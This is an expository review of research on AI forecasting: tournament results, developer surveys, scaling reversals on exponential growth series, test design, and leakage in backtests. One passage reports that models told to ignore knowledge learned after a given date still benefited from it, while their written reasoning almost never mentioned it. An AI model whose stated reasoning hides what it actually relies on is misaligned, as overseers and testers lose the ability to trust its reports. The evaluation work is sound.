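The choice of search service might matter if research is the most useful part of a scaffold. Metaculus tested this in spring with eleven bots that all ran DeepSeek's R1 but searched in different ways. The bot using Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first with an average of 3.47 points (95% interval −2.04 to 8.99), just ahead of the one using AskNews with 3.23 (−0.29 to 6.76). In an earlier comparison across three seasons in 2025, the leading service changed from one season to the next.

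This doesn't prove that all search services are equally good. One of the eleven bots did no research, and even its interval overlapped with that of AskNews. Other experiments found that removing search makes forecasts much worse, especially on questions about recent news, so this test was probably too noisy to detect anything but very large differences. Because the bots answered the same questions, comparing them question by question would be more sensitive than checking whether their intervals overlap. R1 is also an old model, and a newer one might benefit more from a better service.

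### What the bot makers reported

After each tournament, Metaculus asks the developers how they built their bots. In fall 2025, 29 prize winners and 10 other developers answered. The winners' bots made about 28 model calls per question, compared with 7 for the others (p = 0.022). Among the winners, the top 15 spent about $1.40 per question and the lower half about $0.50.

This figure doesn't clearly favour either more inference compute or new reasoning methods, because developers usually split the calls between research, forecasting, criticism and combining forecasts. Four times as many calls could mean more repeats of the same forecast or a more elaborate procedure. It could also mean that the more committed developers both spent more money and took more care.

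The spring 2026 survey was larger and more systematic. Metaculus tested 33 features of the bots against their average peer scores, using the 42 bots that had answered at least 100 questions. None was significantly linked to score after correction for the number of tests. Several of the fall findings also became much weaker.

| Feature | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls per question | 28 for winners, 7 for others (p = 0.022) | r = 0.20 (p = 0.21) |
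| Number of research sources | r = 0.42 | r = 0.19 (p = 0.23) |
| Limiting how extreme a forecast can be | r = 0.48 among winners (p = 0.005) | r = −0.03 (p = 0.85) |
| Calculating base rates explicitly | r = 0.38 among winners (p = 0.032) | r = 0.02 (p = 0.91) |
| Looking up similar questions | 34% of winners, no others (p = 0.04) | r = 0.34 (p = 0.03) |
| Hours of development | r = 0.08 | r = 0.32 (p = 0.04) |

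Here r, which runs from −1 to 1, is the correlation with score. The correction is needed because a survey with many questions will produce some results that look significant by chance. If none of the 33 features mattered, between one and two would still have a p-value below 0.05 on average.

Metaculus used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by 33 divided by its place in the list. The smallest p-value was for using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast (r = 0.42, p = 0.007). Its corrected value is about 0.24, far above the usual limit of 0.05. Hours of development ranked fourth (p = 0.039), with a corrected value of about 0.32 (0.039 × 33/4).

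Four features had uncorrected p-values below 0.05: GPT-5.4, similar questions, hours of development, and web scraping (having a program read whole web pages). If the features were unrelated to score and to each other, four or more would fall below that threshold about 8% of the time. At least one of the four may well have a real effect, but the survey can't show which.

The lack of significant results is also only weak evidence that the features don't matter. A feature would have needed a correlation of almost 0.5 to pass the correction on its own, which is very high for one design choice among dozens. For the number of model calls, the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, which includes both no effect and an effect large enough to matter to any serious competitor.

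The survey also overrepresents successful bots, because prize winners have to fill it in while for everyone else it is optional. Features that most entrants share, such as a frontier model (r = 0.20 in spring), will show little correlation with score, however useful they are.

Even a strong correlation could have several causes. Looking up similar questions is the only practice in the table with a p-value below 0.05 in both seasons, though the wording changed between seasons. In spring the practice included checking prediction markets, so some of these bots may have just copied a good forecast. GPT-5.4's advantage could come from the model itself, or from the kind of developer who switches to a new model as soon as it appears.

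In the spring survey, bots that recalibrated their forecasts by using code to move them further from 50% tended to score lower (r = −0.30, p = 0.055). This correlation could be chance, but it is what one would expect if newer models are more often overconfident than overcautious.

Surveys like these are most useful for suggesting experiments. A developer can test whether 28 calls are better than 7 by running the same bot both ways on the same questions, which removes differences in skill, money and effort between developers.

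### Claims about trading profits

Some forecasting companies say their systems make large profits. The founder of Preseen told the blog Astral Codex Ten that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to perform independently of the overall market. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, believes both companies but has published no trading records that would confirm their claims.

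The Kalshi claim is less far-fetched than it sounds. Suppose the market prices Yes at 60% and a trader believes the true chance is 66%. Under the Kelly rule, a betting strategy designed to make money grow as fast as possible over many bets, the trader's money is multiplied by 0.66/0.60 = 1.10 if the answer is Yes and by 0.34/0.40 = 0.85 if it is No. These are the same ratios that Metaculus uses in its head-to-head score, with the market as the rival. Turning $35 into $2 million means multiplying it by about 57,000, which takes

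100 × ln(57,000) ≈ 1,095 points.

Over 1,000 bets made one after another, that is an average lead over the market of only 1.1 points per bet, before fees. That lead would be too small to detect in a Metaculus tournament.

A trader can also choose which questions to bet on, while a tournament entrant loses points by skipping them. According to Astral Codex Ten, an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for the few with bad prices, and only a few thousand dollars can be bet on each before the price corrects. The founder of Preseen said the result couldn't be repeated at a larger scale, because the AI had already taken most of the easy money and others were now competing for it. Such profits would be at least as much evidence of speed and diligence as of better judgment.

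That would also explain why results look much less impressive in tests on broad sets of questions, such as Dominus's comparison of ForecastBench entries with the market price. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, likewise reports only a tie with the market on interest-rate decisions.

Success stories also reach the public much more often than failures, because a company can attract customers and investors by announcing that it turned $35 into a fortune but has no reason to announce that it lost $35. The length of the record matters too for the stock-market claim. If a portfolio's returns typically vary by 15% a year, about one in twenty portfolios picked without skill would gain 25% or more in a year by luck.

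The companies could support the claims by publishing every trade from every account they ran, including the ones that lost money, with times, prices and fees confirmed by the exchange or an auditor. A large number of separate bets would be stronger evidence than a large total profit, which can come mostly from one lucky bet. Forecasts recorded before each trade would also help, because a system can profit by reacting to news a few minutes before other traders without forecasting any better than they do.

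Public contests already give better evidence of these companies' skill, though not of their profits. Preseen's bots came second and fifth in the spring bot tournament, and one of them beat every human in Market Pulse, a Metaculus contest about finance. The entry futuresearch had an average score good enough for the top five in the spring tournament, but it answered only 51 of the 297 questions.

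## Tasks on which stronger models do not forecast better

Newer models generally get better forecasting scores, but those scores are averages over many questions, most of them yes-or-no. These averages can hide types of questions on which stronger models do no better, or even do worse. In May 2026, researchers reported one such case in forecasting how large a fast-growing quantity will become when its growth could suddenly stop.

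Each model gave a quantile forecast, which consists of five values instead of one probability: the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles. A 90th percentile of 2,000 measles cases means a forecast of a 10% chance of more than 2,000 cases. For that percentile, the penalty is 0.9 points for each case by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.1 points for each case by which it falls short. A forecaster therefore minimizes its expected penalty by giving the value it thinks has a 10% chance of being exceeded. The penalties for all five percentiles together approximate the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), where lower is better.

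The researchers tested 29 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, and ranked them by Epoch AI's capability index. A positive correlation below means that more capable models forecast better.

The first test used games of FreeCiv, a strategy game, between computer players. The models read a summary of the first 60 turns and forecast quantities such as a civilization's territory or treasury. The correlation was 0.45 on yes-or-no questions about these games, but −0.42 on the quantile forecasts furthest ahead. The reversal was strongest for treasuries, which fell by more than 40% from their peak in 91% of games. Stronger models did slightly better at forecasting the number of technologies, which can't fall.

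The second test used 50 simulated epidemics. The models saw 60 days of unlabelled daily counts and forecast up to 210 days ahead. After those 60 days, an intervention cut transmission by 30% to 70%. The correlation was −0.57. In control series that grew linearly before a drop, it was above +0.5. The problem therefore requires accelerating growth before the sudden drop, as well as the drop itself.

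The reversal also appeared in real data on COVID-19, US house prices and 12 episodes of hyperinflation. The researchers chose these cases because the trend had broken, so the cases don't show how often the problem would arise in practice. The measles data are better for judging that, because they cover 1,339 US state seasons from 1928 to 1962, whether or not the outbreak was unusual. The correlation was −0.40 at 16 weeks ahead. Leaving out three Mistral models weakened it to −0.20, which could easily be chance, but keeping only the most capable model from each of 16 product lines strengthened it to −0.53.

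### Very large errors in the upper tail

Most of the models' measles forecasts were too low. In forecasts made 16 weeks ahead, only 21% of outcomes fell below the models' 90th percentile, when 90% should have. Stronger models set this percentile higher, which was usually an improvement, but they scored worse because some of their forecasts were far too high. Several of the better models had an average CRPS (lower is better) of around 400 on measles, while o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4.1 Fast each averaged over 100,000.

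Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake with Brazilian inflation in the late 1980s. Its response included the possibility of a currency reform stopping the rise, but its median forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

A yes-or-no question may not reveal such an error at all. Suppose an outbreak is equally likely to end at 500 or 3,000 cases, and the question is whether it will exceed 1,000.

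| | Cautious model | Bold model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of more than 1,000 cases | 30% | 50% |
| Expected Brier score | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 90th percentile | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Expected penalty for that percentile | 525 | 9,825 |

The bold model answers the yes-or-no question perfectly, but its 90th percentile is absurdly high. The CRPS penalizes this because it is equivalent to adding up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. The bold model gives at least a 10% chance of exceeding each number between 3,000 and 100,000. Each of these 97,000 errors adds at least 0.01 to the score, for a total of at least 970.

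The measles forecasts followed this pattern. When the researchers turned them into yes-or-no forecasts at nine thresholds spread across the actual outcomes, stronger models did better at every threshold, so their extra error must have come mostly from giving too much probability to numbers higher than almost all of those outcomes. This error matters a lot to an insurer setting aside money for the worst case, but little to a hospital deciding whether it will need one more ward.

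ForecastBench can't detect this error because all its questions are yes-or-no. Metaculus's tournaments include numeric questions, but forecasts of quantities such as monthly aircraft deliveries are unlikely to be off by a factor of a thousand.

### Model size and later training

The 29 models differ in much more than training compute. To separate some of the causes, the researchers compared the 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Each model continued the series of numbers ten times for each of 100 simulated epidemics. The table gives the median CRPS for forecasts 210 days ahead.

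| Llama 3.1 model | Epidemics | Straight-line growth |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, before later training | 190 | 5.3 |
| 70B, after later training | 230 | 6.4 |
| 405B, before later training | 680 | 5.4 |
| 405B, after later training | 23,000 | 5.4 |

The larger model forecast epidemics less accurately than the smaller one even before the later training, which then made it worse still. The later training increased the error at least tenfold in 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. This training combined instruction tuning, human feedback and safety training, so the experiment can't show which of them increased the error.

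This is direct evidence against relying on larger training runs alone for this task. But the error should be easy to catch. No simulated population had more than a million people, yet the large assistant's average CRPS was 3.6 × 10^16, even after the researchers removed the most extreme cases. A program given the population size could have capped the forecasts. The models had neither the population size nor the information that the numbers counted infections.

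Telling models what the numbers meant removed the reversal for COVID-19 and weakened it for measles and house prices. It didn't help with hyperinflation, although models recognised the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked about those episodes. A prompt that mentioned a possible break in the trend made the hyperinflation forecasts worse.

Extended reasoning didn't help much either. Turning it on for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 changed their measles scores at 16 weeks by less than 5%.

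### Tests of newer models

In November, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, including Claude Fable, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It used FreeCiv again, along with a city simulator and a new epidemic simulator. The researchers replayed each situation 1,000 times with different random events to compare each forecast with the whole range of outcomes. This time, stronger models gave better quantile forecasts in all three, with correlations of 0.59 in FreeCiv, 0.82 in the city simulator and 0.75 in the epidemic simulator.

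The newer models probably aren't the main reason for the change. Nine of the 24 were also in the May study, and ranking only those nine by their November FreeCiv scores still gives a correlation of about 0.5. The questions also changed. The new FreeCiv set had no numeric questions about treasuries, and leaving treasuries out of the May results had already weakened the reversal to −0.26 on the quantities that often decline. Most of the quantities in the new set also grew strongly after turn 60, which favours models that expect growth.

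In the new epidemics, the models had information on how the disease spread and on the population size of 5,000, so their forecasts had an obvious limit. These results therefore don't show whether Claude Fable would still overshoot on an unlabelled series that grows faster and faster, but they suggest that the May result depends heavily on what information the model has and which quantities it forecasts.

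The models could still have forecast much better. In FreeCiv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the models' 75th percentile 55.8% of the time, rather than the expected 25% or less. In the epidemics without vaccination, only 7 of the 24 models beat a forecast from standard epidemic equations that used the same information. Lee and colleagues ran the models without tools and mostly at their lowest reasoning settings. A model that could write a short program might have solved the epidemic equations itself.

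On 750 yes-or-no FreeCiv questions with true probabilities between 5% and 95%, more capable models were not clearly more accurate (a correlation of 0.18, with an interval from −0.25 to 0.55). Claude Fable's average squared error against the true probability was about 0.166, worse than the 0.131 of the much older DeepSeek V3.

Stronger models were better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. But every model was biased towards No, and differences in the size of that bias largely determined the scores. Recalibration might therefore help more here than a stronger model. The bias would probably do less harm on ordinary questions, because Lee and colleagues deliberately spread the true probabilities evenly across the range. In a small check, more reasoning helped five of seven models, but all seven still did worse than always answering 50%.

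Lee and colleagues suggest using simulated worlds for training as well. If 700 of 1,000 replays end in Yes, a developer can reward a model for a forecast close to 70%, instead of for matching a single outcome. Simulators can also produce any number of questions about rare events and sudden breaks in a trend. No one has yet tested whether the lessons would carry over to real events.

### Model upgrades without search

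A stronger model may also fail to forecast better because it has no new information. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six models 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions without any news, search results or market prices. About half of the questions resolved after June 30, 2025. On those, a forecaster who always answered with the actual share of Yes outcomes, about 32%, would have scored 0.216. This baseline is slightly demanding, because nobody could have known that share exactly in advance.

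The four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, beating the baseline by 0.024 to 0.033. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.210, which is not clearly different from the baseline, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.234, which is clearly worse. The table shows how upgrading a model changed its score on the same questions. A negative change is an improvement.

| Upgrade | Change in Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
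| Qwen2.5 7B to 32B | −0.024 | −0.035 to −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | +0.004 | −0.004 to +0.011 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 to 4.6 | +0.009 | +0.001 to +0.017 |

Switching from Sonnet to the more expensive Opus made no significant difference to forecasting performance in either generation. The only clear test of model size is the Qwen comparison, in which the larger model forecast better.

Sonnet 4.6 showed no progress over Sonnet 4.5, but the two came out only a few months apart. At ForecastBench's overall pace of 0.016 points a year, the expected improvement would be well under 0.01. However, Sonnet 4.6 also apparently didn't benefit from its later training data, which ran about six months further and could have included the answers to 480 of the questions that resolved after Sonnet 4.5's cutoff.

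The decline from Opus 4.1 to 4.6 is weak evidence that the newer model forecasts worse. About half of the decline comes from 98 questions on politics and geopolitics. On the 34 geopolitical questions, the score worsened from 0.102 to 0.229. Several questions may depend on the same event, which would make the interval too narrow. With five comparisons in the study, there was also a fair chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

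Li and colleagues conclude that higher scores on reasoning benchmarks do not make frontier models better forecasters. They tested four Claude models without any news, which can't support such a broad claim. In their breakdown of Opus's Brier score of 0.193, calibration errors accounted for only 0.012. Most of the rest is remaining uncertainty, which search could probably reduce.

The tests by Chi and colleagues support the same conclusion. Without search, GPT-5.4 picked the right answer 52.7% of the time, compared with 53.4% for the much older GPT-4o. With search, GPT-5.4 did better, at 67.3% to GPT-4o's 59.3%. The comparison is rough because GPT-5.4's results cover only 55 questions and GPT-4o's cover 118.

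### Whether correct forecasts rest on valid reasoning

A model can also score better without forecasting better, for example by remembering outcomes. Without search, GPT-5.4 was right 69.2% of the time on Chi and colleagues' questions. Its accuracy fell to 52.7% after they removed questions that had opened before its knowledge cutoff. The remaining questions may have been harder, but much of the model's apparent skill was probably recall.

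To check the reasoning itself, Chi and colleagues had AI agents build a timeline of the events that led to each resolved question's outcome. They then counted how many of the five most important events appeared in the forecasters' maps of causes and effects.

| Condition | Key events found, correct forecasts | Key events found, wrong forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Causal map without search | 5.1% | 4.7% |
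| Causal map with search | 10.8% | 8.0% |
| Causal map with search, one day before resolution | 15.0% | 12.9% |

Agents identified only slightly more key events in correct forecasts than in wrong ones. When agents both searched and drew a map, the difference in sources was larger. Of the articles cited in correct forecasts, 62.6% were relevant in hindsight, compared with 48.0% in wrong ones. This doesn't prove that better sources produced the correct answers, because an easy question may have both an obvious outcome and plenty of relevant news coverage.

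The low percentages also exaggerate how bad the reasoning was. An event counted only if the wording was similar and the dates were within a week of each other. Some key events happened after the forecast date, so the agent would have had to predict them. And the timelines contained mistakes. Human reviewers accepted 68% of the 492 events they checked and rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event.

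Simulations allow a cleaner test, because replays show how much a new fact should change a forecast. Lee and colleagues told models one thing that had happened in a FreeCiv game, for example that a civilization had lost three cities, and asked them to forecast again. When the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But across all the questions, their forecasts moved by 17 points on average, while the true probabilities changed by only 7. After the update, no model did better than a forecast based only on the average result from other games, without the new fact.

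## What evidence would tell the two views apart

Metaculus has compared models with more and less reasoning, and Murphy has compared a scaffold with and without its parts. Neither test shows whether a good method still helps once the model behind it improves. A factorial test could show this, because it would try every combination of model and method.

The simplest version of the test combines an older or newer model with low or high reasoning effort and a plain prompt or a new method. All eight combinations forecast the same live questions within the same hour, so that none has later news. Either all of them see market prices or none do, since copying a price hides differences between models. The tester records what each forecast cost.

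Reasoning effort is hard to control in an experiment. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) backtested 15 models at various settings on 300 questions and scored them on a 100-point scale. GPT-5.4 scored 6.3 points higher at high effort than at its default, but the high-effort runs also used a different temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 7.1 points higher at low effort than at its default. A tester should therefore change only the effort setting and record how many tokens each model used.

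### What each view predicts

| Comparison | If the compute view is right | If the methods view is right |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older model, both with the plain prompt | The newer model is clearly better | The newer model is only slightly better |
| High and low effort, both with the plain prompt | Newer models gain at least as much from high effort as older ones | The gain is small and levels off |
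| New method and plain prompt, as models improve | The method's advantage shrinks | The advantage holds or grows |
| New method and plain prompt at equal cost | Extra reasoning or samples catch up with the method | The method stays ahead |
| Larger and smaller models trained by one recipe | Each tenfold increase in training compute keeps helping | The gains fade at large sizes |

The two views disagree most about what happens to the method's advantage as models improve. The following Brier scores are invented to illustrate the difference.

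| Invented scores | Plain prompt, low effort | Plain prompt, high effort | Method, low effort | Method, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.170 | 0.160 | 0.145 | 0.140 |
| Newer model | 0.150 | 0.135 | 0.134 | 0.130 |

At high effort, the method improves the older model's score by 0.020 and the newer model's by only 0.005. The newer model with a plain prompt (0.135) also beats the older model with the method (0.140), so a developer could have skipped the method and waited for the newer model. These results would support the compute view.

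If the newer model had scored 0.115 with the method, the method's advantage over the plain prompt would have held at 0.020. Better models would then be enough to keep forecasts improving, though the method would still help. If it had scored 0.105, the advantage would have grown to 0.030. The strongest evidence for the methods view would be an advantage that kept growing while the plain prompt's scores stopped improving.

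An advantage can also shrink for reasons unrelated to the compute view. For example, the scores may be close to the limit of what anyone could predict. The tester can rule this out only if another forecaster does much better with the same information.

The method may also suit the older model better, because the method's developer wrote the prompts for that model. Testers could run both the original method and a version adjusted for the newer model, and spend as much time adjusting the plain prompt as they spend adjusting the method.

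Developers also keep inventing methods, and each new one might give a lead of 0.020 that the next generation of models erases. The best forecasts at any given time would then require the latest method, even though better models would reach the same accuracy a few months later. To detect this pattern, the tester would have to repeat the test every year with both the original method and that year's best one.

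### Comparisons at equal cost

A new method usually uses more computation than a plain prompt, so it should have to outperform plain prompting on the same budget. If the method costs $1.00 per question at high effort and one plain forecast costs $0.05, the plain-prompt baseline should also have $1.00 per question. That would pay for twenty forecasts to average, a longer chain of thought, or a more expensive model.

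Suppose averaging twenty forecasts improves the newer model's plain score from 0.135 to 0.131. The method's advantage then falls from 0.005 to 0.001. If averaging also improves the older model's plain score from 0.160 to 0.154, the method's advantage on that model is still 0.014.

Averaging more samples soon stops helping, so a tester who spends the whole dollar on samples may be comparing the method with a weak baseline. It would be better to try several ways of spending the dollar on one set of questions, then compare the best one with the method on another set. Using the same questions for both steps would favour the plain prompt, because the best way of spending the dollar would have been chosen partly for its luck on those questions.

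*Allocation, Not Volume*, by Aboutorabi, de Rassenfosse and colleagues, reports the closest existing experiment. It compares three ways of using inference compute on 228 yes-or-no ForecastBench questions that resolved after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The table shows the results with GPT-5.4 mini.

| Procedure | Correct answers | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Spend more only where a cheap first forecast is uncertain | 80.7% | $0.18 |
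| Combine several forecasts | 78.1% | $0.90 |
| Have a critic review a forecast | 76.8% | $1.67 |

The cheapest procedure was also the most accurate, but it led the second most accurate by only about six questions, which could easily be luck. The cost saving is much clearer, and it held with several other models. Counting correct answers is also crude, because a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%. All three procedures use multiple agents, so a test of the two views would also need a plain prompt with $0.18 of reasoning.

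Price is an imperfect measure of compute because it includes profit margins and can change overnight. Ma and colleagues paid $0.49 to run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on their 300 questions and $64.74 to run Claude Opus 4.6, which scored only two points higher. A good report would therefore list tokens, searches and model calls as well as dollars. Hariri and colleagues recommend reporting resources separately when they have no common unit, and counting calls to any model that judges the answers.

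The result can also depend on the token budget. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in cybersecurity, newer models gain more from large budgets than older ones. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could usually complete tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the length of these tasks rose to about 14 hours. If forecasting worked the same way, a test with a small budget would underestimate what newer models can do with a plain prompt, and so exaggerate the method's value.

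More compute may not help forecasting in the same way, because the gains appear strongest where a model can check its own work. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. The tester could check whether more spending improves forecasts by repeating the equal-cost comparison at, say, $0.10, $1 and $10 per question.

### Separating training compute from better algorithms

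If the method helps the newer model less than the older one, the factorial test can't show whether the cause is extra training compute or better data and algorithms.

Model families trained with one recipe at several sizes can help with this, as they did when Ho and colleagues studied general benchmarks. The scores below, again invented, show how this could work with live forecasting questions.

| Training compute | Older family | Newer family |
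|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations | 0.180 | not trained |
| 10²⁴ operations | 0.165 | 0.155 |
| 10²⁵ operations | 0.150 | 0.140 |

Within each family, ten times as much training compute improves the score by 0.015. At equal compute, the newer family scores 0.010 better, which must come from its data and algorithms. Replacing the older family's middle model with the newer family's largest would therefore improve the score by 0.025, with 0.015 due to compute and 0.010 to better data and algorithms.

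The tester should also run the new method on every model in the table. If its advantage shrinks from the small to the large model within one family, extra training compute has made the method less useful, which directly supports the compute view. If the advantage shrinks only between families, the better recipe is the more likely cause. Testing copies of a model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning could show the effect of that training in the same way.

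Comparing models within a family isn't a perfect test. If the smaller models learned by imitating the largest one, their compute totals are misleadingly low. Later training may also affect large and small models differently, as it did in the epidemic forecasts with Llama 3.1. Outsiders can run this test only on families whose developers publish both the models and their training compute. That usually excludes the best commercial models, though their developers could run the test themselves.

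### How many questions the test needs

The differences in these examples are small, so the test needs a lot of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two systems question by question. A surprising outcome hurts both forecasts, so much of the luck cancels out when the tester subtracts one score from the other. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of s, the number of independent questions needed to detect an average difference of δ is

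n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ².

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ if there is one.

Suppose s is 0.12, roughly its value when two forecasts differ by 13 percentage points and the true chance is 70%. Detecting a difference of 0.01 then takes 7.85 × 0.0144 / 0.0001, or about 1,130 questions. Detecting 0.005 takes about 4,500, because halving the difference quadruples the number of questions needed. A difference of 0.01 equals more than seven months of progress at the pace seen on ForecastBench, so even a test with 1,130 questions would miss many useful improvements.

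A change in the method's advantage is harder to measure than the advantage itself, because the tester has to subtract one noisy difference from another. If the method's effects on the two models are uncorrelated across questions, the subtraction doubles the variance, and the tester needs twice as many questions. If the correlation is 0.5, the number of questions needed stays the same.

Questions that depend on the same event, such as one election, raise the required number of questions, n, further. With m questions per event and a correlation of c between their paired differences, the tester has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)c. With ten questions per event and a correlation of 0.1, the test needs 1.9 times as many questions.

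| What the test has to detect | Questions for 0.01 | Questions for 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| The method's advantage on one model | 1,130 | 4,500 |
| The same, with ten questions per event | 2,150 | 8,600 |
| A change in the advantage between models, unrelated effects | 2,260 | 9,000 |
| The same, with ten questions per event | 4,300 | 17,200 |

The correction can be much larger. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error. Offsetting an increase of that size would require nine times as many questions.

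Running each combination several times per question and averaging the *scores* also reduces noise, though not the luck in how events turn out. Averaging the *forecasts* before scoring would instead test a new system that combines several answers.

A simple check is to run one of the eight combinations twice as if it were two different systems. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes this kind of null test, in which the true difference is known to be zero. If such comparisons are significant much more than 5% of the time, the tester has underestimated the noise. This seems to be common, as the same paper cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

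The tester also needs to decide in advance what counts as no advantage, since the lack of a significant difference isn't enough to show there is none. A reasonable rule would be that the method no longer matters if the whole 95% interval lies between −0.005 and 0.005. With 1,130 questions, the interval extends 0.007 either side of the measured difference, which is too wide to fit in that range. With 4,500 questions, it extends 0.0035, so it fits if the measured difference is close to zero.

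Metaculus scored 297 questions in its spring 2026 tournament. At three tournaments a year, collecting 1,130 questions would take about 15 months, and 4,500 would take five years. ForecastBench could supply 1,130 in five weeks, but many of its questions depend on the same wars or stock market, so they provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent questions would.

### How backtests mislead

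Backtests can provide thousands of resolved questions at once, but they make it easy to mistake leaked information for skill, and the leaks can bias the results towards either view.

Search is the most obvious problem. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports searches on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions, limited to pages dated before each question opened. For 71% of the questions, Google returned at least one page with major information from after that date, and for 41% it returned a page that gave away the answer. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

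Often someone had edited the page later. For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile launches, Google returned a database first published in 2017 whose owners had kept adding launches through 2023. A 2016 article contained no later information, but the list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date on the page doesn't always help. One page was labeled as last updated in 2020 but mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.

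These leaks greatly improve the scores. On 93 questions where Google had returned a page with the answer, gpt-oss-120b had a Brier score of 0.242 when given only clean pages and 0.108 when given pages with major leaks. El Lahib and colleagues chose these questions because their answers had leaked, so the effect on a whole backtest would be smaller. It could still be far larger than the differences of 0.005 or 0.01 the factorial test has to detect.

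Search leaks tend to favour new methods over plain prompts, because many new methods read more pages. Ma and colleagues used a second model to remove leaked search results, and an audit found that 1.37% of the remaining results contained facts from after the forecast date. If leaks were spread evenly, the chance of seeing at least one would be 7% for a forecaster that read five results and 50% for one that read fifty. A method that searches more could therefore score better just because it was more likely to find the answer.

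The filter removed nearly 60% of the results, including harmless ones such as schedules of future events. Four models scored 13 to 16 points lower with the filter than with a date limit alone. That drop is larger than the 11-point gap between the best and worst of the 27 model settings in the main test, so the choice of filter could affect scores more than the choice of model.

Even with a perfect date filter, search results can hint at later events, because search engines rank old pages by what people find important now. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with a search for "wuhan" that had a cutoff of December 2018. The results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the COVID-19 pandemic.

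Knowledge cutoffs are imprecise too. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o, and the model's answers normally disclaimed knowledge of any meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, November 15. This may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a possible November meeting. Paleka and colleagues suggest using only events from at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or from after the model's release.

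Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by telling a model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 questions. Without the instruction, the models did much better on questions resolved before their training cutoffs than on later ones. The instruction closed only 48% of that gap. Human forecasters did about equally well on both sets, so the earlier questions weren't much easier.

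The leftover advantage was also larger for reasoning models, at 0.086 Brier points compared with 0.064 for the others. A backtest that relied on this instruction would overstate the accuracy of both groups, but it could do so by about 0.02 points more for reasoning models, which would wrongly favour the compute view. Reading the models' reasoning would rarely reveal the problem, because nearly 99% of the reasoning models' written explanations didn't mention later events, even though their forecasts still benefited from knowing about them.

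Questions can also give away their answers. Suppose someone in 2025 backtested a model on a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if the answer was No. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one early test had resolved early in this way. They recommend using a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the backtest.

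Questions written from old news are often worse, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. When Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on such questions, with four possible answers each, it got up to 80% right without any news, compared with 25% for guessing. A system trained on similar questions could learn the same shortcuts and look like a success for outcome-based training.

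A question set can also be skewed without leaking anything. In one count of ForecastBench's questions, half came from a single database of armed conflicts and used two templates. A method that starts from a statistical formula would probably do well on these but much worse on questions about court rulings. Live tests can be skewed too, so a tester should report the method's advantage separately for each kind of question.

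### What live tests and dated archives cost

Live questions prevent leakage, and the forecasts themselves are affordable. The top bots in Metaculus's fall 2025 survey spent about $1.40 per question. At that rate for each combination, running all eight would cost around $13,000 for 1,130 questions and around $50,000 for 4,500.

The larger drawback of live forecasting tests is the delay. Testers have to wait for the events, and newer models may come out before the results do. Questions also can't be reused, because a method invented next year can't make a live forecast about this year's events. And few testers will wait years for the answers to long-range questions.

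Dated archives make questions reusable. If a tester saves copies of news pages when they first appear, later edits can't change those copies, and another researcher can run a new method on the same evidence. But an archive contains less than the live web, and building one takes continuous work. Searching it with a modern search model can also bring back the bias towards subjects that later became important. Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple word matching or an older search model instead, though either may find fewer useful pages.

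An archive also can't test a model's forecasting on outcomes it learned in training, and a model released next year will probably have learned this year's outcomes. Paleka and colleagues note that the usable period is shrinking, as developers train models on more recent data and replace them sooner.

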